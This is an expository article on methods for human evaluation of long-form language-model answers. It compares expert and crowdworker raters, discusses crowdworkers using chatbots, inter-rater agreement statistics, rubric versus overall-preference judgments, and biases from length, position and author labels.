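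The volunteers reported spending about two minutes on each pair of answers. A pair averaged about 480 words, which takes two minutes to read at a normal adult speed of 240 words a minute. The volunteers therefore had time to read both answers once but hardly any time to look anything up, whereas Xu and colleagues' experts had 15 to 30 minutes.

Xu and colleagues also compared 50 written justifications from their experts with 50 from the raters in the WebGPT study, whom they describe as crowdworkers. All of these raters had compared a human answer with a model's. The experts mentioned factual accuracy in 36 justifications and the crowdworkers in 20. Completeness was a deciding factor for experts 12 times and for crowdworkers 6 times. Ease of understanding was the most common deciding factor in both groups, and was decisive equally often in each. The crowdworkers were much more likely to decide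 based on conciseness or specific details.

One expert marked an answer down for its account of blood thinners, pointing out that these drugs can't break up clots. Most readers have no reason to question the answer's claim that they can. An expert comparing two explanations for baldness noticed that neither discussed genetics, which the expert considered a major cause. Omissions are especially hard for lay readers to notice because nothing in the text looks wrong.

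The counts are hard to compare, however. The two groups judged different questions and different models, so the experts may have seen more factual errors. WebGPT's raters could read quoted sources, and their written justifications were optional. The experts' justifications were about three times as long, which gave them more room to mention any particular quality. In samples of 50, a difference of 36 to 20 is unlikely to be chance, but 12 to 6 could easily be. The counts also measure only what raters considered, and an expert who mentions accuracy can still be wrong about it.

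The case for using experts to judge accuracy therefore rests only partly on these counts. It also rests on the volunteers' own reports and on the fact that a rater can't recognise a false claim without knowing the subject or checking a source. Quoted sources make checking easier, but they leave a rater dependent on whoever chose the quotations.

### Raters who use chatbots

Most of the evidence about crowdworkers comes from Mechanical Turk, which Amazon closed on 30 September 2026. *Amazon Mechanical Turk to Shut Down Sept. 30 After 21 Years* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported the plan in August, and CloudResearch's *Connect*, a page advertising a competing service, reproduces the closing notice. Error rates measured on Mechanical Turk may not apply to the platforms researchers use now. But a fixed payment per task rewards speed on any platform, and workers can now finish quickly by giving the task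 to a chatbot.

Estimates of how often online workers use language models vary because researchers have measured different things. Simone Zhang, Janet Xu and AJ Alvero surveyed about 800 people on Prolific, a platform that recruits participants for research. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, nearly a third said they had used language models in some of their survey work. That figure counts people who did so once the same as people who do it every day, so it doesn't measure how often they use the models.

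*Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* reports a check of keystrokes recorded from 928 Prolific participants between May and July 2025, looking for pasted text and for answers too long for the number of keys pressed. About 9% of participants had submitted something they apparently hadn't written themselves, even though the studies included measures to deter this.

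Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a third group of researchers, who looked for responses that software had produced without a person. They flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, but about 16% of 400 responses from Mechanical Turk. The flagged responses were poor, so the researchers suspect they came from simple scripts of a kind that existed long before chatbots. Prolific funded the work and built the detection tool. Sean Westwood, a political scientist who had shown that chatbots could complete surveys, objected that outsiders can't verify the results without access to the tool. The participants also had high approval ratings, so less selective recruitment might produce more false responses.

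These studies concern surveys and written responses, and they don't measure how often raters let a chatbot choose between two answers. Raters may be less tempted to use a chatbot in an A/B test, because clicking at random is even easier. But a click also leaves no wording or typing to examine for signs of chatbot use.

A chatbot's votes can do more damage than random ones because they turn part of a human test into a test by an LLM judge, with that judge's bias toward certain answers. If careful readers choose A 60% of the time, but a fifth of the votes come from a chatbot that chooses A 30% of the time, A's expected win share is 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 30%, or 54%. With random votes in place of the chatbot's, it would be 58%. Raters who consult the same chatbot will also tend to agree with one another, so kappa could rise as the data gets worse.

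### Current screening methods

Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, asked 155 researchers about this problem. Of the 100 who had collected written responses from crowdworkers, 44 had noticed workers using language models. Thirty-one of those 44 had taken precautions beforehand:

- 21 had warned workers against using a language model.
- 19 had included attention checks, which are questions that anyone reading properly should get right.
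- 10 had disabled copying and pasting.
- 6 had used CAPTCHAs, which are puzzles meant to block automated programs.

These figures show that the precautions sometimes fail, but not how often, because researchers whose precautions worked would have had nothing to notice. Experiments give clearer evidence. *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use* found that workers used language models less when asked not to, and also when using them was made less convenient, but use remained common.

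To detect chatbot use after collecting responses, researchers most often looked for a chatbot's writing style or suspiciously fast work. Judging style is subjective, and Velutharambath and colleagues conclude that no automatic detector is reliable enough to establish whether a rater used a chatbot. Fast work is worth excluding whatever the cause. Prolific also offers an authenticity check, but it works on written answers.

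Researchers running an A/B test can therefore ask for a short written reason with each choice and record the typing. Requiring a reason makes it harder to click without reading, but it also gives workers more incentive to use a chatbot. A determined worker could still ask a chatbot for a verdict and type the reason by hand.

Tests with planted errors are good at excluding careless people, but a chatbot may pass them easily. In the keystroke study, participants who had apparently outsourced their answers scored up to 1.5 standard deviations higher than the others. Three chatbots that completed the survey described by Retraction Watch also did better than people on nearly all measures. Researchers who recruit the highest scorers from an unsupervised test may therefore be selecting chatbot users.

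Supervised sessions, in person or online, are the most secure option. Researchers can also use a smaller group of raters whom they know and check regularly, which one respondent to Velutharambath and colleagues' survey preferred. Experts need checking too. Xu and colleagues paid $3.25 per pair, or between $6.50 and $13 an hour, which gives even a qualified person some incentive to hurry.

A chatbot might help raters check a date or a chemical formula more accurately, and researchers could allow this if raters disclose it. But a preference question measures the rater's own reaction, which a chatbot's opinion can't replace.

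### What crowdworkers can judge

Crowdworkers are suitable for only some judgments. The table applies to crowdworkers who have enough time, have passed a supervised screening test and are not using a chatbot.

| Judgment | Suitable for crowdworkers? | What else they need |
|---|---|---|
| Does the answer stay on the question? | Yes | Many judgments, to average out individual errors |
| Is it easy to follow? | Yes | A background similar to the intended readers' |
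| Does it repeat or contradict itself? | Yes, if they read closely | Practice on examples with known faults |
| Does a source support its claims? | Yes, if they read closely | A short source and a test with planted errors |
| Are its claims true? | Not for specialist subjects | Reliable sources, or replacement by domain experts |
| Does it omit anything important? | Rarely | A list of essential points prepared by experts |

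As with the side-by-side story ratings, the average judgment of many workers is more reliable than any single judgment. Crowdworkers may therefore be able to identify which of two systems stays on topic more often, even if they cannot reliably tell which of two particular answers stays on topic.

Current systems also rarely make mistakes as obvious as GPT-2's. A study that found crowdworkers could judge an old system adequately is weak evidence that they can tell two good new ones apart, so researchers need to test raters on faults as subtle as those they expect in the new systems' answers.

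Better raters don't always cost much more. Karpinska and colleagues paid $144 to have Mechanical Turk workers rate 200 stories, $187.50 for teachers they knew, and $262.50 for teachers from Upwork. But judging coherence in a short story is relatively quick. Checking a technical answer can take an expert half an hour, so the difference in cost would be much larger if researchers paid experts properly for that time.

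### The case for lay readers

A good reply to the argument for experts is that most long-form answers are for people who don't know the subject, so those people should decide whether an answer is clear and useful. An economist who understands inflation may not notice that an explanation skips a step or uses an unfamiliar term. A reader who gets lost there has found a real fault, even if the economist finds the passage clear. Xu and colleagues similarly point out that one of the main purposes of a long-form answer is to explain something to a non-expert.

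This reply is right about clarity. The answer is supposed to improve lay readers' own understanding, so they are more than a cheaper substitute for experts here. But crowdworkers may be poor stand-ins for lay readers. The person who asked why boats are white wanted to know, while a worker paid to rate the answer may have no interest in boats and may not try to follow the explanation. Raters who choose questions that interest them would be closer to real readers.

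Usefulness is harder to judge, because it depends partly on whether the answer is true. Clark and colleagues recommend asking whether a text is useful instead of whether it seems human, and cite the advice comparisons in *TuringAdvice* as an example. Lay readers can say whether advice addresses their problem and whether they could act on it, but they can't always say whether acting on it would help. A clear explanation that blood thinners dissolve clots may seem very useful to someone who has been prescribed them, but it would give them a false belief about their treatment.

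Researchers can measure part of this without relying on readers' impressions. They can give each person one of the two answers at random, take it away, and ask them questions about the subject. An expert writes the questions and marks the responses. Someone who found the explanation of blood thinners clear and convincing would then give a wrong response about what the drugs do.

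## What agreement between raters shows, and what to ask them

Researchers rarely know the right verdict on a pair of long-form answers, so they often judge raters by how often they agree with one another. But agreement also depends on which answers the raters compare and how the researchers calculate it, so a single figure can make raters look better or worse than they are.

### When nearly every label is the same

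*PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) tested whether AI assistants know when to apply a user's remembered preferences. For 400 situations from the test, two people marked whether the user's request was natural and answerable.

| | Rater 2 accepts | Rater 2 rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 accepts | 391 | 6 | 397 |
| Rater 1 rejects | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 394 | 6 | 400 |

The raters agreed on 391 situations, or 97.75%. Because both accepted nearly everything, the agreement expected by chance was 0.9925 × 0.985 + 0.0075 × 0.015, or 97.77%. Observed agreement was slightly lower, so kappa was −0.010. The raters also agreed 99.25% of the time on whether the remembered preference suited the situation. About half of the situations were meant to suit it, so chance agreement was only about 50%, and kappa was 0.985.

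Other studies report the same pattern. *MARCH* (2025) reports a low kappa for the quality of long answers because nearly every label was "Yes". In *The Coverage Illusion* (2026), three people rated 100 answers from a system that answers questions using retrieved documents. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.01 for whether the sources supported the answers, where nearly all scores were high, and 0.50 for the answers' relevance, where scores varied more. Both papers say that the low figures don't reflect real disagreement.

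The raters seldom contradicted one another, but this doesn't show that they would have noticed a bad answer, since people who approved everything without reading would have produced much the same data. In the *PairPref* check, the two raters made nine rejections between them and never rejected the same situation. Researchers can report agreement on rejections separately, and include some answers with planted faults so that rejections are less rare.

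Some versions of kappa avoid the problem by ignoring how often raters use each label. Randolph's kappa sets chance agreement at 50% for any two-way choice, and for the table above it would be 0.955. That is a fair measure of the raters' consistency, but it doesn't show that they never agreed on a rejection.

In an A/B test, kappa depends on how the choices are labelled. Suppose two raters each prefer the reference to the system in 83% of pairs, and they agree on 80% of pairs. If the labels are "system" and "reference", chance agreement is 72% and kappa is 0.29. If the labels are "first answer" and "second answer", in random order, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.60. Only the second kappa includes the agreement that comes from both raters favouring the reference overall.

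### How to count ties

Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, had pairs of experts compare the same research reports. The experts agreed 55.0% of the time when a tie from one and a choice from the other counted as disagreement. The researchers report 82.9% agreement with half credit for these cases. That can't be quite right, because even half credit for all of the remaining 45% would give only 77.5%. They may have given full credit instead.

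The rule for ties greatly affects measured agreement. Suppose two raters judge 100 pairs. They choose the same answer 45 times, both call a tie 10 times, and choose opposite answers 15 times. In the other 30 pairs, one calls a tie and the other chooses an answer. If both raters call ties equally often and otherwise choose each side equally often, the results are as follows.

| How a tie against a choice counts | Agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
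|---|---|---|---|
| As a disagreement | 55% | 34% | 0.31 |
| As half an agreement | 70% | 53% | 0.36 |
| As an agreement | 85% | 72% | 0.47 |
| Not at all: leave out every pair with a tie | 75% | 50% | 0.50 |

Half credit is a reasonable default, because a tie is closer to either choice than the two choices are to each other. Leaving out ties tends to remove the hardest pairs. Whichever rule researchers use, they can also report how often raters chose opposite answers, which is 15% here under every rule. The 70.8% agreement between GDPval's graders includes half credit, so it isn't comparable with the 55.0% above.

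### Close systems and difficult texts

Agreement also falls when the systems are close in quality. In Hwang and colleagues' comparison of six systems, experts agreed on 73.1% of the pairs between the best and worst systems, but on only 55.3% of those between the two best. If the researchers spread the comparisons evenly, each figure comes from about 40 pairs, so the size of the gap is uncertain. GDPval found a similar pattern, with graders agreeing most about the weakest models.

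A study with high agreement may therefore have had careful raters or merely an easy comparison. As systems improve and become more alike, agreement between the same raters will probably fall even if the raters are as careful as before.

Individual texts also differ in difficulty. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), which deals with sorting texts into categories rather than with preferences, experts agreed with one another 93% of the time on texts that several language models had labelled alike, and 60% of the time on texts the models had labelled differently. The experts' skill was the same in both cases, so the drop must come largely from the texts or the labelling rules.

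### Experts ranking research reports

Hwang and colleagues were checking ScholarQA-CS2, a benchmark for systems that search the scientific literature and write long reports on computer science questions. An LLM judge scores each report on four criteria:

- Coverage: how many of the necessary points the report includes.
- Relevance: how many of its paragraphs address the question.
- Citation recall: how many of its claims have full support from their citations.
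- Citation precision: how many of its citations support the claims they accompany.

The benchmark averages the four scores, and the researchers wanted to know whether this average matched experts' preferences.

They hired five experts through Upwork for about $31 an hour. Four had doctorates and one had a master's degree. For each question, an expert read three reports from different systems and awarded gold, silver and bronze medals, with ties allowed. Each question took an expert 45 to 50 minutes. The 200 questions produced 600 pairs of reports, and two experts judged each pair. These pairs contain less information than 600 separate comparisons would, because an expert who ranks A above B and B above C also ranks A above C.

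The researchers used Kendall's tau-b to measure how closely the benchmark's rankings matched the experts'. It is roughly the share of pairs that both put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders.

| What the correlation compares | All pairs | Pairs on which the experts agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Six systems | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Five systems, without Elicit | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Single reports | 0.25 | 0.36 |

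The benchmark predicted which systems experts preferred moderately well, but only weakly predicted which report they preferred. Averaging over many pairs can produce this difference. If the benchmark agreed with the experts on 60% of pairs and its errors were independent, it would still identify the better of two systems about 90% of the time after 40 pairs.

But averaging doesn't remove errors that always favour the same system. The benchmark ranked Elicit, a commercial research assistant, second of the six, and the experts ranked it fifth. The two rankings order only four of the 15 pairs of systems differently, and three of those include Elicit. The researchers had put all the reports into one format, and they suspect that this made Elicit's reports look worse to the experts. That would explain the exception, but the correlation of 0.40, which includes Elicit, is still the fairer summary.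 With so few systems, removing the one that fits worst can raise a correlation sharply.

On single pairs, the benchmark's verdict matched an expert's 51.6% of the time, nearly as often as two experts matched each other. These similar rates don't show that the benchmark judges reports as well as an expert does, because it matched the experts only 62.4% of the time even when both gave the same verdict and the answer was presumably clearer.

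### Separate criteria and the experts' own questions

The experts' overall preferences were a poor way to check the benchmark's individual criteria, because a report can cover every necessary point and still lose for bad citations. Hwang and colleagues therefore ran two smaller experiments in which experts judged each report on the four criteria before ranking the reports overall. Evaluating three reports this way took about 90 minutes.

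In one experiment, four of the five experts each chose five existing questions in or near their own field. In the other, all five each wrote five new questions on subjects they knew intimately. The table shows how often the benchmark's score on each criterion agreed with the expert's overall preference and with the expert's judgment of that criterion.

| Benchmark's score | Questions near the expert's field: preference → same criterion | Questions the expert wrote: preference → same criterion |
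|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 25.0% → 58.3% | 25.3% → 60.0% |
| Relevance | 31.7% → 43.3% | 22.7% → 54.7% |
| Citation recall | 43.3% → 63.3% | 49.3% → 53.3% |
| Citation precision | 53.3% → 50.0% | 49.3% → 50.7% |
| Average of the four | 65.0% → 66.7% | 57.3% → 58.7% |

The experiments had only 60 and 75 pairs, so each percentage has a sampling error of about six points or more. The gain for coverage is too large and consistent to be chance, but citation precision didn't improve. One reason may be that the experts chose which claims to check, and often chose different ones from the LLM judge. In a follow-up, 15 other researchers checked the same claims as the judge and agreed with it on 69% of claims and 75% of citations. To test an automatic score, raters therefore need to answer the same question about the same piece of text.

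The benchmark's average score matched preferences 57.3% of the time when the experts had written the questions and 65.0% when they had not. Hwang and colleagues conclude that an LLM judge resembles someone with general knowledge of a field more than a specialist in the exact topic. These figures are weak evidence for that, because chance alone could produce a gap this large. The two experiments also used different questions, and one of the systems changed.

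A review of 151 disagreements about relevance supports the conclusion better. The researchers showed experts the passages on which the experts had disagreed with the LLM judge, with the judge's reasoning where available. Experts insisted on their original verdict only 15% to 17% of the time, whether they were judging their own questions or questions near their field. Those judging questions near their field switched to the LLM's verdict more often, while those judging their own questions more often called the difference subjective. People who wrote a question know what they wanted to find out, so they may be better at recognising when both verdicts are defensible. But their purpose may be unusual, so another reader with the same question might want something else.

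### Carelessness, mistakes and different values

Careful raters can disagree because they want different things from an answer. One may prefer the broader of the two answers about baldness, while another prefers the more detailed one. In the last two experiments, one expert tended to prefer the reports they had rated highest for relevance and coverage, while another gave more weight to citation recall and relevance. Each expert judged at most ten questions in these experiments, so chance probably explains some of the difference.

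Researchers can look for lasting differences between raters by repeating some pairs after the raters have had time to forget them. If all raters had the same view and made only random mistakes, two raters would agree about as often as one rater agreed with their own earlier verdicts. Raters who agree with themselves and with others 65% of the time are probably just inconsistent. If they agree with themselves 90% of the time but with others only 65%, they have stable views that differ. The test needs a fair number of repeated pairs. In *CQA-Eval* (Bologna, Pan and colleagues, 2025), physicians rated six medical answers a second time, which was too few to support a conclusion.

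A rater's preference can be consistent and still rest on a mistake. Someone who wrongly believes that blood thinners dissolve clots will consistently prefer an answer that says they do. Researchers can ask raters for their reasons, show them a reliable source on the disputed fact, and let them choose again. A rater who changes their choice had probably made a mistake. One who accepts the correction but keeps the same choice probably gives more weight to something else, such as clarity.

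The right response to disagreement depends on its cause. Better screening and shorter sessions reduce carelessness, and giving raters sources reduces factual mistakes. Differences in values are part of what a preference test measures, so researchers shouldn't exclude the minority or make raters discuss a pair until they agree. A 60% win share for system A could mean that every reader slightly prefers A, or that 60% of readers always want A's detailed answers and 40% always want B's short ones. In the second case, it might be best to offer both.

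### Lawyers comparing and scoring the same work

If raters weigh qualities differently, a detailed scoring guide might work better than an overall choice. *JUDGMENTBENCH* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 51 lawyers and 30 legal tasks, such as drafting a client email about a merger. The researchers told Claude Opus 4.6 to write answers that were "excellent", "good" or "intermediate" in depth, precision, completeness, clear reasoning, judgment and nuance. They generated 50 versions at each level for each task, so lawyers rarely saw the same text.

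The lawyers alternated between two methods. On one task, they scored an answer from each level with a rubric, a list of criteria that legal experts had written for that task. On the next, they chose the better answer overall in each of the three pairs. The researchers counted how often each method put the higher-level answer first, counting tied rubric scores as half.

| | Overall choice | Rubric |
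|---|---|---|
| Higher-level answer came first | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Median time | 1.92 minutes per pair | 4.73 minutes per answer |
| Average rank correlation with the intended order, after pooling the judgments on each task | 0.908 | 0.150 |

The advantage of 12.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 6.7 to 18.6) is unlikely to be due to chance. It arose partly because the rubrics often failed to separate the answers. When the researchers compared answers from different levels on a single criterion, about three-quarters of the comparisons were ties.

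Pooling choices can produce the high correlation of 0.908 even if individual lawyers weren't very accurate. There were about 17 choices for each task and pair of levels. If each choice had an independent two-thirds chance of favouring the higher level, the majority would favour it about 92% of the time. The pooled choices put the levels in the intended order 91% of the time. Pooling many rubric scores doesn't help in the same way if the rubric rewards different qualities from those the researchers varied.

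The lawyers chose quickly, which is an advantage but also a reason for caution. At 240 words a minute, a person can read about 460 words in 1.92 minutes. In half of the pairs, one answer was at least 595 words longer than the other, so the longer answer alone would have taken more time than that to read. The lawyers saw each answer in two of the three comparisons, so they may have already read some answers, but many lawyers probably skimmed. By comparison, Hwang and colleagues' experts spent about 16 minutes on each report.

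### Are quality levels made by prompting a fair standard?

All of these results assume that an answer written to be "excellent" is better than one written to be "good". There are some good reasons to accept this. If Yang and colleagues had defined quality by lawyers' preferences, the overall choices would have won automatically, and if they had defined it by rubric scores, the rubrics would have won. Setting the levels in advance avoids both problems. A lawyer with more than 30 years of experience also reviewed the answers and thought they differed in roughly the way junior lawyers' work does.

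But the labels give each answer's intended quality, which may differ from its actual quality. Some "good" answers may be better than the "excellent" answers beside them, so a perfect rater wouldn't necessarily score 100%. When the researchers checked the levels with GPT-5.4, it preferred "excellent" to "good" in 69 of 100 pairs and "good" to "intermediate" in 67. They had chosen levels that were hard to tell apart so that the comparisons wouldn't be too easy.

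The higher-level answers may also have had more faults. When grading with the rubrics, GPT-5.4 gave them more points for meeting criteria but deducted more for errors and irrelevant material.

| Intended level | Average points earned | Average points deducted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intermediate | 9.4 | 1.9 | 7.5 |
| Good | 9.9 | 2.3 | 7.6 |
| Excellent | 10.3 | 3.0 | 7.3 |

If those deductions were correct, the "excellent" answers contained both more good material and more mistakes, so a client might reasonably not prefer them. The lawyers' own rubric scores support this explanation less clearly, because ignoring their deductions barely changed the order.

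Lawyers with four to seven years in practice chose the higher-level answer 74.3% of the time, compared with 55.7% for those with at least 20 years. The second group had only seven lawyers, but if the levels measured legal quality well, the most experienced lawyers would probably not have agreed with them least often. The higher-level answers were also almost always longer, so a preference for length would have produced many of the same choices.

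Prompting also raised or lowered all six qualities together, whereas real answers are often strong in some and weak in others. The researchers tested answers that mixed high and low levels, with GPT-5.4 as the judge, and found a similar advantage for overall choices, but they didn't repeat this test with lawyers.

The standard therefore fairly tests whether raters notice the difference the researchers made, but it is much weaker evidence that they choose the better legal work. Planting faults, such as a wrong filing deadline, would make a stricter test, because the faulty copy would certainly be worse and almost the same length. Rubrics might do better on that test, since a good one would include the deadline.

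### Adding up separate criteria

Asking raters which answer is better overall lets them consider anything that matters to them, including qualities the researchers didn't think of, but it doesn't show why they preferred one answer. Asking them to judge the answers on separate criteria shows why, and researchers can combine those judgments into an overall score if they know how much each criterion matters.

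Kamoda, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Influence of Evaluation Aspects on Long-Form Response Assessment*, estimated these weights for 300 ELI5 questions. Each question had two answers from Reddit and two from ChatGPT. Three Mechanical Turk workers rated every answer for factuality and overall acceptability, both from 0 to 3. They also rated its amount of information and its formality from −1 (too little) to 1 (too much). Each task came with ten web pages for checking facts. The researchers then found the formula that best predicted acceptability:

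$$\text{acceptability} = 3 - 2.05 \times \frac{3 - \text{factuality}}{3} - 0.74 \times |\text{information}| - 0.34 \times |\text{formality}|$$

An accurate answer that is too short and too casual scores 3 − 0.74 − 0.34, or about 1.9. An answer with a factuality of 1 and no other fault scores 1.6. On held-out answers, the formula's predictions correlated with the workers' ratings at 0.85.

This suggests that the workers cared most about accuracy, but the same people rated the criteria and overall acceptability in one sitting. A worker who liked an answer may have rated everything about it generously, which would make the criteria seem to predict acceptability better than they do.

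Factuality was also the criterion on which workers agreed least. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.31 for factuality, 0.37 for formality, 0.48 for acceptability and 0.50 for amount of information. The paper's main figure, 0.74, pools all four kinds of rating, but only the separate figures describe agreement about the answers. Formality scores are mostly near 0 and factuality scores mostly near 2 or 3, so in the pooled data workers would seem to agree even if they knew only which scale they were using.

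A weighted sum can also underweight serious errors. Lowering the factuality rating from 3 to 2 reduces an answer's score by 0.68 points, less than the 0.74 it loses for giving slightly too much information. That may be acceptable for a question about recorded voices, but not if the one error is a dangerous dose of a medicine.

### Judging smaller units

Rating a whole answer for accuracy is hard because most long answers are partly right. Raters can instead judge each sentence or clause, and researchers can calculate the share that is correct. In *LongEval*, Krishna and colleagues compared the two methods on 120 summaries of stories and biomedical articles. Raters judged only whether the original text supported the summary.

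On a 100-point scale, the typical spread between raters of the same summary was 14.0 points when they rated it as a whole and 7.8 when they judged its clauses. For the stories, the spread fell from 18.5 to 6.8. Different groups of raters used the two methods on the stories, which may explain some of that drop, but the spread also fell for the biomedical articles, from 11.8 to 7.3. Some of the improvement comes from averaging, since a mistake about one clause has little effect on a score based on many. Both methods put the systems in the same order, so the main benefits were greater precision and knowing which clauses were wrong.

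The method is slow, but raters don't have to judge every clause. When they judged a random half of the clauses, the scores had a rank correlation of 0.78 to 0.89 with scores based on all of them, although the spread between raters rose by 30% to 40%. A random half can miss a rare error, so judging only half is riskier with systems that seldom make mistakes.

Bologna and colleagues tested rating in smaller units on long-form answers to 100 patients' questions. Each question had one answer from physicians and two from language models. Six physicians judged some answers as a whole and others sentence by sentence, with three physicians per answer. The table shows their agreement, measured by Randolph's kappa.

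| Criterion | Whole answer | Single sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Is it medically correct? | 0.74 | 0.90 |
| Does it address the question? | 0.71 | 0.32 |
| Does it mention the risks? | 0.24 | 0.43 |

Rating individual sentences improved agreement on correctness but made agreement on relevance much worse. A physician can usually check a claim about a drug on its own, but a sentence of background may be relevant only because of what follows it. Agreement about risks was low with both methods. The apparent gain from rating sentences almost disappeared, with agreement at 0.27, when the researchers counted an answer as mentioning risks if any of its sentences did. A missing warning is also hard to notice when rating one sentence at a time.

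The 0.90 for correctness may somewhat overstate agreement, since Randolph's kappa would be high if nearly all the sentences were correct. Judging six sentences took 460 seconds per answer on average, compared with 239 for judging the whole answer. Judging three sentences gave much the same ranking of answers as judging six, with a correlation above 0.8, and would take about as long as judging the whole answer once.

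### Ranking or diagnosis

Hwang and colleagues found that preferences reveal little about individual criteria, while Yang and colleagues found that criteria were a poor way to recover an overall order. These results are compatible because raters can choose the better answer in each pair, which is all a ranking needs, without agreeing on their reasons. Diagnosing an answer also requires identifying its particular strengths and faults, which an overall choice doesn't record.

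| What researchers want to know | What to ask raters |
|---|---|
| Which system do readers prefer? | Which answer is better overall, with a tie allowed |
| What should developers improve? | A separate question about each quality |
| Which claims are false? | Whether each sentence or clause is correct, with sources |
| Is anything important missing? | Whether the whole answer covers a list of essential points |
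| Does an automatic score for one quality work? | The same question as the automatic judge, about the same text |

Researchers who want both a ranking and a diagnosis should ask raters for their overall choice before asking them to judge individual criteria. Raters who have just counted faulty citations may give citations more weight in the overall choice. This may have happened in Hwang and colleagues' smaller experiments, where experts judged the criteria first. In those experiments, the benchmark's average score matched the experts' preferences 65.0% and 57.3% of the time, compared with 51.6% in the main study, but the questions also differed. Using separate groups of raters for the two tasks avoids the problem.

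A system can also rank higher in preference votes but do worse when experts diagnose its faults. Suppose readers prefer system A's answers 60% of the time because they are clearer, but experts find twice as many false claims in them as in system B's. More votes won't settle which system is better, because that depends on how much harm the false claims could do. For medical advice, researchers could set a maximum error rate before the test and use readers' preferences only to choose among the systems that meet it.

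## Length, style and other influences on preference

Raters may agree with one another because they share a bias. Suppose they choose the longer answer 90% of the time, whatever it contains. Two such raters would agree on 82% of pairs (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). With the answers in random order, chance agreement is 50%, so kappa is 0.64, which would count as good agreement.

### Answers with planted faults

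Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, tested which faults raters notice. They had GPT-4 answer 40 general questions in 12 ways. Half of the versions were about 100 words long and the rest about 50. Some were correct, and others contained factual errors, spelling mistakes or bad grammar. They checked every answer and edited those that lacked the intended fault. One answer with major errors recommended dealing with stress by drinking ten cups of coffee a day and practising "Floga", a mixture of flute-playing and yoga.

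Mechanical Turk workers made 5,280 comparisons, which covered every pair of versions in both orders. Twenty experts judged 200 of these. They held at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country but weren't domain experts, since the questions needed no special knowledge. Two early LLM judges, GPT-4 and Claude-1, also compared the answers.

Wu and Aji summarised the choices as Elo ratings, which are also used in chess. Ratings start at 1,000, and an answer rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of the time.

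| Version of the answer | Crowdworkers | Experts | GPT-4 | Claude-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 100 words | 1091 | 1162 | 1482 | 1320 |
| Correct, 50 words | 970 | 1029 | 1096 | 1052 |
| About three minor factual errors, 100 words | 1032 | 1024 | 1206 | 1182 |
| About three major factual errors, 100 words | 1025 | 892 | 861 | 979 |
| Spelling mistakes, 100 words | 1041 | 1138 | 1213 | 1126 |
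| Bad grammar, 100 words | 1015 | 1108 | 771 | 904 |

The crowdworkers hardly penalised factual errors. Their ratings imply that a correct answer would beat one with three major errors only 59% of the time, but would beat a correct answer half as long 67% of the time. The experts' ratings imply that the correct answer would beat the one with major errors 83% of the time. Each version appeared in only about 33 of the experts' comparisons, so their ratings have a sampling error of roughly 60 points, but the 270-point gap between these two answers is much too large to be due to chance.

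Both LLM judges rated answers with bad grammar below answers with major factual errors, and both rated a long answer with three minor errors above a short correct one. They also agreed with each other far more than any other two groups did, with a kappa of 0.51 compared with 0.14 or less. A researcher who chose judges by agreement would therefore have picked these two, despite these mistakes. Newer LLM judges may not make them.

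Asking about accuracy separately helped GPT-4, which rated the short correct answers at 1158 and the long ones with three minor errors at 993, reversing its earlier ranking. The separate question didn't help the crowdworkers, who gave short answers almost the same accuracy rating whether they were correct (963) or had major errors (955).

### Screen position

Wu and Aji's experts tended to choose the second answer. The crowdworkers' preference is unclear, because the paper describes them as almost unbiased in one place and as clearly favouring the first answer in another.

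Other studies have found that the order of answers has little effect on people's choices. *Cheems* (2025), a study of Chinese-language preferences, reports no significant position preference among human raters, although GPT-4o tended to choose the later answer. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) analysed 137,293 votes from Compar:IA, a French government website where visitors choose between two unlabelled chatbot answers. The answer listed first won 49.94% of them. However, the average could also be near 50% if some people favoured the first answer and others the second, which would still make the votes less informative.

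### Labels that name the author

Being told who wrote a text can change people's choices considerably. In *Human Bias in the Face of AI*, Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues (2024) showed Mechanical Turk workers pairs of texts, one by a person and one by a language model. Some workers saw no labels, some saw the correct labels "Human Generated" and "AI Generated", and others saw those labels swapped. The texts were the same in all three conditions, and no worker saw more than one condition for the same kind of text.

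| Kind of text | Human text preferred, no labels | Correct labels | Swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrased Wikipedia introductions | 48.8% | 64.8% | 31.6% |
| News summaries | 45.0% | 60.8% | 23.5% |
| Persuasive paragraphs | 48.9% | 63.7% | 31.6% |

The "over 30%" preference that Zhu and colleagues report for text labelled as human is a relative increase. For the rephrased introductions, for example, the rise from 48.8% to 64.8% is 16 percentage points, or about a third.

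Averaging the last two columns gives 48%, 42% and 48%, close to the results without labels. Workers therefore seem to have judged the texts much as they would have without labels, except that they favoured whichever text was labelled as human by an extra 16 to 19 points. The comparison is imperfect because workers who saw no labels had to guess which text was human before choosing, and the guess may have influenced their choice.

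If a quarter of the raters in an unlabelled test recognised the chatbot's style and reacted to it as strongly as these workers reacted to a label, the human writer's win share would rise by about 4 percentage points.

### Length and formatting in public votes

Length is often a strong predictor of preference. In *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which collected votes on chatbots that AI agents had trained, the longer answer won 72% of the decided votes. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) reports that the preferred answers to clinical questions were also longer, but no better on the qualities that matter most for safety. The effect may have a limit, since the human raters in *Cheems* tended to favour the longer answer when the difference was moderate and the shorter one when it was very large, though neither tendency was pronounced.

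Formatting is harder to assess because longer answers also tend to have more headings, lists and bold text. In the Compar:IA votes, Zilinskas and colleagues measured how much a model's odds of winning rose when its answer had one standard deviation more bold text than its opponent's. The increase was 27% when they considered bold text alone, 19% when they accounted for other formatting, and 11% when they also accounted for length and language. With an 11% increase in the odds, the answer with more bold text would win 52.6% of otherwise even contests.

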